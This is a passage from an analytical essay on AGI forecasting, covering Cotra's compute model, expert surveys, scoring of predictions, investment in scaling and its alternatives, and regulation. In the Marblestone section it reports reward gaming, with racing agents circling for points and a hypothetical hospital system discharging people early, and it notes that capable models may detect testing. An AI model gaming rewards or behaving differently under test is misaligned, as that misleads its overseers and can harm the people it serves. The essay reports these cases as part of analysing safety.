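With 10.7 in place of 3.6, the 22-year wait in the example shrinks to 12. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, measured in logarithms. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, equivalent to progress of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI, about 30% a year, because researchers can't work directly on a goal that nobody has reached. She also warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

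The study measured progress on an easy task. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard ones, which fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed at the time how much Cotra's model depended on thin evidence about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities.

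Cotra was therefore roughly right about spending and chip prices and wrong about algorithms. Her date could still prove right, although she moved it to 2040 in 2022, and the original model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as typical forecasts now predict. Alexander is more generous, pointing out that the 2023 model, with Epoch AI's growth rates, predicts AGI in 2030, which he says matches the current mood. But that match doesn't confirm the model, and nobody can check its most important number, the amount of computation AGI needs, until somebody builds AGI. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the related point that Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

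A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast. The reader thought that if she had used a better figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that only one usable study existed, so she had little choice. The suspicion is hard to test, and it would apply equally to people whose forecasts now cluster around 2030.

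### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. As Alexander reports the argument, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. The computation a task takes depends on the approach, so if nobody knows which approach will produce AGI, an estimate of the computation required may describe a machine that nobody ever builds. Alexander compares this to flight. People couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and this took more than steadily improving something they already had.

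Alexander answers that no such break has happened. He finds only two bends in the trends. Training runs began growing faster in about 2010, and the length of tasks AI could do began growing faster in about 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He considers the second bend too small to count as a new paradigm. That is a judgement call, since reasoning models combined an old network design with a new way of training and using it. The record does show that a forecaster who ignored unknown future methods could still get useful answers about the next five years.

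The objection is much stronger for Cotra's question. If Sutskever is right that AI lacks a basic principle of learning, a trend in computation can't show when someone will find it. But Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, arguing that either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something better before the 2050s. Alexander says this has been "basically on the mark" so far, but the argument doesn't give a date, and AGI hasn't arrived by either route.

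### What surveys of experts measure

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. A panel began work on the study in summer 2024, and AAAI (2025) published it in March 2025.

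About 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and bodies, so the 76% may describe a smaller group than 475. Those who answered the reasoning questions were sympathetic to Marcus's side, with 62% expecting at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning to be symbolic.

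The larger difficulty is that the word "current" is ambiguous. Reasoning models were new at the time of the survey, and many respondents probably had in mind larger versions of the chatbots they knew. Systems in late 2026 are trained with far more reinforcement learning, use much more computation on each answer, and run programs and proof checkers. If one of their successors reaches human level, the 76% could say that this took new approaches, and supporters of scaling could say that it was the same approach with more compute. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what a fairly academic group believed in early 2025, but it can't settle which side was right.

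Other surveys collect predicted dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, describes the largest recent one, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to adopt the machines, moved from 2164 to 2116.

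Those movements are the best measure here of how far experts underestimated progress. When forecasters use everything they know, surprises should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so a 13-year jump in one year suggests that AI had improved much faster than most of them expected. Forecasts on the website Metaculus moved even further, from about 50 years away to about five. But the survey answers are now three years old and predate reasoning models. They also depend heavily on wording, as the two milestones sound similar but their medians are 69 years apart.

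### Giving a probability a fair mark

A forecast with odds can't simply be right or wrong. One common method, the Brier score, takes the probability p that someone gave to an event and compares it with the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (p − x)<sup>2</sup>

A lower Brier score is better. If we take Amodei's confidence in the country of geniuses by March 2029 as 75%, he will score 0.06 if it arrives and 0.56 if it doesn't. A sceptic who said 10% would score 0.81 if it arrives and 0.01 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true confidence. Someone who believes 75% can expect an average of 0.19 by saying so, and 0.25 by claiming to be certain.

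A single outcome proves little, because events with a 75% chance should fail to happen a quarter of the time. A fair judgement needs many forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues say too few of the field's forecasts have come due so far. Yearly surveys, such as the one behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, should gradually help.

Hit rates also depend on how difficult the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Marcus's confident forecasts for 2025 had a hit rate of 94%, or 16 out of 17. But if any well-informed person would have given each of those forecasts a 95% chance, that is about what we would expect from someone with no special insight. A simple sign that a prediction was easy is that the opposite outcome would have surprised people. A fair comparison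 would be between two people who gave odds on the same questions at the same time.

It also helps to fix the list of predictions in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop the failures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic about fast progress, made dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh review, and another followed in 2026. An outsider maintains the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which lists the evidence for and against each prediction in *AI 2027* and what would change its status. This outside check is a useful addition because most of the forecasters here have graded themselves.

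### Words that can't lose

Neither Altman's prediction of "computers that can think" nor much of what Marcus wrote in 2022 can be scored as right or wrong. Marcus objected that the measures that improved with scale didn't capture "genuine comprehension". If a model later passes a harder test, a critic can say it did so without comprehension, while a supporter can blame a failure on the test harness or format and wait for the next version.

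Both sides have the same freedom in interpreting "AGI". Some readers of Astral Codex Ten think today's chatbots already qualify because they can attempt almost any intellectual task. Others think no machine will ever be "as smart as humans", since AI is already far better than people at some things and far worse at others. One reader compares the term to "cyborg", which never seems to include people with pacemakers because pacemakers already exist.

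Forecasters can avoid this by naming a task, a date and a judge. Marcus did so in a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about a list of tasks. He predicted that no system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, and by his own count he was right. The Automated Coder milestone is defined almost as clearly, although outsiders would have to guess what a company would prefer to do.

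Better definitions would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

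## What follows for the pace and direction of AI development

Much of the disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive comes from disagreement over how to reach it. Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting" and sort forecasters by their answer. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning needs significant new ideas. Some of them expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical ones expect it in the 2050s or later.

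### If scaling is enough

If compute is the main thing missing, when AGI arrives depends on how much more compute it needs and how fast people can supply it. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary figure, that it needs a thousand times more effective compute than today's best models, counting better algorithms as extra compute. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, that would take just under three years. If spending stopped growing, the rate would fall to about fourfold a year by Genewein's estimate, and it would take five years. In this example, investors' decisions about spending could move the date by a couple of years.

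Investors have some reason to hesitate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Over the past year they had $62 billion left after such spending, down 70%. Fitzgerald expects them to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. That is still fast growth, but much slower than the recent rate. A credit squeeze would slow growth further, and anyone who believes in scaling should then expect AGI later.

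### If an idea is missing

If AGI needs another idea on the scale of the transformer, someone may have it next year or in 40 years.

If AGI depends on a new idea, it could arrive unexpectedly early, though people often treat this as a reason to expect it late. On the scaling view, companies have to build the necessary computers first, and outsiders can watch them do it. If only an idea is missing, those computers may already exist. Sutskever thinks finding the idea needn't take the largest computers, and whoever found it could then run it on computers that companies had built for something else.

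### Putting the two views together

Few people are certain about the route, so a sensible forecast has to combine the two views. The numbers in this example are for illustration only. If scaling is enough, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the six years from 2029 to 2034. If an idea is missing, suppose that each year from 2027 onwards there is a 4% chance that someone finds it and builds AGI with it. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is then

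p × S(t) + (1 − p) × (1 − 0.96<sup>t</sup>)

Here p is the probability that scaling is enough, and S(t) is the chance of arrival within t years if it is. For the end of 2034, t is 8, S(t) is 1 and 1 − 0.96<sup>8</sup> is 0.28. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely gets a 64% chance of arrival by then (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.28).

| Probability that scaling is enough | Median date | By end of 2028 | By end of 2034 | After 2050 |
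|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2031 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 2032 | 2% | 86% | 8% |
| 50% | 2033 | 4% | 64% | 19% |
| 20% | 2038 | 6% | 42% | 30% |
| 0% | 2043 | 8% | 28% | 38% |

Comparing medians misses most of the disagreement. Someone certain that scaling is enough and someone who gives it even odds have medians less than two years apart, but the first sees no chance that AGI comes after 2050 and the second sees a 19% chance. That 19% is sensitive to the yearly chance of finding the missing idea, which is the least certain number. If that yearly chance is 2% instead of 4%, the second person's median moves by about seven months, but their chance of a date after 2050 rises to 31%.

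If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2031, someone who started with a 50% probability that scaling is enough should lower it to 38%, because AGI would be more likely to arrive by then if scaling were enough.

The example leaves out the possibility that AI itself finds the idea, which would make the yearly chance rise over time. It also covers only the date when AGI first exists. The people Sarma and colleagues call "economic skeptics" may expect AGI soon and still think the economy will change slowly, because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to give approval, and manufacturers have to build robots. Electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. Supporters of fast adoption reply that an AGI, unlike electricity, could help with its own installation.

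### Where the money goes

Investors are mostly betting on compute. The four companies above and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, may together spend up to $828 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The best-known companies that want to replace or supplement LLMs have raised far less. The figures below come from *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised Ineffable; Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026); a World Labs announcement (2026); and The Information. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* gives no amount for Oak Lab.

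| Company | Led by | Bet | Raised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learning only from experience | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (founder) | Abstract world models | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | Models of three-dimensional space | $1 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | LLMs joined to symbolic methods | $13.5 million |
| Oak Lab | Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed | Learning that never stops | No figure announced |

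The total is about $3.1 billion, or 0.4% of the $828 billion. At their third-quarter rate, Fitzgerald's four companies spend that much in less than a day and a half. Another such company, Emulate, was seeking up to $700 million in September, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

The comparison understates support for the alternatives. Much of the $828 billion pays for running AI products and renting out computers, and the same chips can run other kinds of AI. A new company's first funding round may also have to last for years. The large companies also explore alternatives. Google DeepMind and Meta work on world models, and Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs.

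The $828 billion in spending also doesn't show that scaling is enough. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may spend this much because it can't risk letting a competitor reach human-level AI first, whatever it privately thinks of the odds that scaling will work. The companies that spend most also make some of the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts aren't independent evidence.

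Alternatives to scaling are harder to count because companies choose their own labels. In March the chief executive of AMI Labs, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". Some of these alternatives will also need scale. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, compares today's world models to GPT-2, and Transformer concludes that they need much more data. In September World Labs (2026) agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, partly to get "closer to the hardware". If these companies succeed, they will want the same data centres as their rivals.

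Oak Lab is the clearest exception. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Nobody is close to building one. One forecast puts the power of the leading training systems of 2028 to 2030 at two gigawatts, which would be enough to run 100 million such agents. Oak Lab's approach is the most radical alternative to scaling, and if it worked it could bring the most sudden change, because the data centres to run its agents would already exist.

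### Understanding before building

Some people think developers should understand their systems before making them stronger, because testing covers only the situations that testers think of. For example, the New York taxi model trained on shortest routes did very well on ordinary journeys but failed when detours were frequent. Someone could have predicted this failure by knowing how poor the model's internal map was, but not from its score alone. Not understanding a system becomes more dangerous as it improves, because people give stronger systems more important work.

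By this argument, researchers need to understand particular networks rather than develop a theory of human thought. They might gain that understanding without such a theory, and a good theory of how children learn wouldn't necessarily explain what a given network will do in a power station. Cao's explicit concepts might help, because people can read them, as they could read MYCIN's rules.

One reply is LeCun's point that theory usually follows practice, as it did with the steam engine. This is right about what people can build, but less reassuring about safety. Steam boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers learned partly by studying them. They could do so because each explosion was local and left everyone else alive to learn from it. People disagree about whether the worst AI failures would also be local.

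A better argument for building stronger systems before understanding current ones is that people learn about strong systems by studying them. Cammarata's work supports this, since a better-designed network was far easier to interpret than the one that had made neurons look hopelessly tangled. Anyone who had refused to build newer networks until they understood the old one would have spent a long time on a misleading example. But this argument only justifies having a strong model in the laboratory, not releasing it or immediately starting on the next one, and researchers already have far more networks than they can explain.

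Complete understanding is probably too much to ask. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, relying instead on trials and experience. The comparison is imperfect because a capable model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested. A more practical demand would be for developers to predict where a model will fail and then test those predictions. This wouldn't require a complete theory, and the results would be hard to fake for long if outsiders chose the test cases.

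### Marblestone's warning

People who want AI to learn more like humans rarely ask whether that would make it safer. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks it could make AI less safe, and told Transformer that an AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous".

He argues that an LLM picks up an approximation of human values from the writing it learns to predict. Those values average out to something fairly normal, which developers can adjust to make the model honest, helpful and harmless. A system that learns only from its own experience has no such starting point. It learns whatever earns reward, and people are bad at specifying everything they want in a reward.

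Transformer gives an example from OpenAI's early days. Researchers trained agents to drive boats in a racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the way. The agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In a hospital, a reward for short waiting times might similarly teach a system to send people home too early. LLMs are trained on a lot of human writing, which at least shows that this isn't what hospitals are for. Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising LLMs first.

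Ineffable's plan closely fits his description. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin sum up the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." They present not copying people as an advantage, because the system then isn't limited to what people know, but it worries Marblestone.

The argument is persuasive about systems that start from nothing, but it applies less well to some other systems. LeCun's robot learned from video and works towards a goal picture that a person supplies, so it isn't trying to maximise a score over its lifetime. Cao's system contains an LLM, so it doesn't start from nothing. People also learn from reward, and most of them don't behave like the boats. Evolution gave people social instincts as well as a way of learning, so a machine that copied only the learning might be dangerous, while one that copied both might not be. To build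 a machine with both, we would need to understand those instincts much better.

LLMs aren't clearly safe either. The human writing they learn from contains plenty of fraud and manipulation as well as ordinary decency. Developers also now add large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards results much as the boat race did. If Marblestone is right, the advantage of LLMs may shrink as that phase of training grows, but nobody has measured how much of it remains.

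### Rules that count operations

Some laws use training compute to decide which models face extra rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A California law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and also counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

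Compute has advantages as a trigger for regulation, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can check it against chips and electricity bills, and a high threshold exempts small companies. But such a rule makes sense only under assumptions close to those behind scaling, namely that more compute generally means a more capable and more dangerous model, and that a dangerous model can't be made with much less.

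The rule becomes less effective as methods improve. If methods become three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, which is below both thresholds. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, the same drop would take less than two years. Lawmakers could keep lowering the thresholds, but the rule would then cover many harmless models. A rule about training also misses the compute used when a model answers, which o3 used to raise its score on the first ARC puzzles.

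A system that learned in a completely new way could fall outside the rule. A machine that learned at the speed Moravec estimated for the brain, 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, would need about 3,000 years to reach the European threshold. People who think human-level AI still needs a new idea therefore have a particular reason to distrust compute thresholds. If they also accept Marblestone's argument, they should worry most about the systems these thresholds miss.

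Rules can instead depend on what AI is able to do. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% estimate for Claude uses a different definition, but it suggests that the second trigger isn't far off. Such triggers work whether progress comes from scaling or understanding, but they come late because nobody can test an ability until the system exists. Combining a compute threshold before training with an ability test before release would cover some of the gaps in each.

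### Slowing down, and who should want it

Sarma and colleagues mention movements that call for a pause or moratorium on frontier AI. What such a measure would achieve depends on the route to AGI. If scaling is enough, a limit on the size of training runs would delay AGI for about as long as governments could enforce it. If AGI requires a new idea, the same limit might do little. It could push talented people towards methods that need less compute, and if chip factories kept running, whoever found the idea would have more hardware to use. The effect of a ban on systems above a certain level of ability wouldn't depend on the route in this way, but somebody would have to predict how capable a new method's systems would be.

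People who doubt scaling disagree about whether to slow AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Marcus and LeCun both doubt that bigger LLMs will lead to human-level AI, but Marcus signed the letter, while LeCun publicly disagreed with its premise. A doubter can be calm because they think dangerous AI is far away, or worried because people already rely on unreliable systems and the idea needed for human-level AI could arrive with little warning.

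People who believe in scaling are similarly divided over whether to build AGI. Amodei thinks AGI is probably close and runs a company that is trying to build it. Someone else could accept his timeline and still conclude that he should stop building it.

A claim about whether scaling or understanding will lead to human-level AI provides probabilities and helps identify which measures would work. It doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, how to weigh a cure that arrives ten years earlier against a small chance of disaster, or who should decide for everyone else. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently.

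Suppose a precaution must be in place by the end of 2028 and would completely prevent some loss if AGI arrived by then. In the example above, someone who gives scaling even odds puts the chance of arrival at 4%, so the precaution is worth having, on average, if the loss is more than 25 times its cost. Someone certain that an idea is missing puts the chance at 8%, so the loss only has to be more than about 13 times the cost. The sceptic about scaling has more reason to prepare here, but only because the example rules out an early success for scaling. Changing one's mind about the route changes the threshold by a factor of two, while people's estimates of how bad the loss would be can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

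Governments already prepare for events they consider unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They want AI plans that can change as evidence comes in, with measures introduced at different times. Help for workers, for instance, can follow observed changes in the job market, while safety and security measures should follow what the systems can do. But if AGI arrives within a few years, there may be too little time to adapt in stages, so some preparation has to come before anyone knows which route was right.
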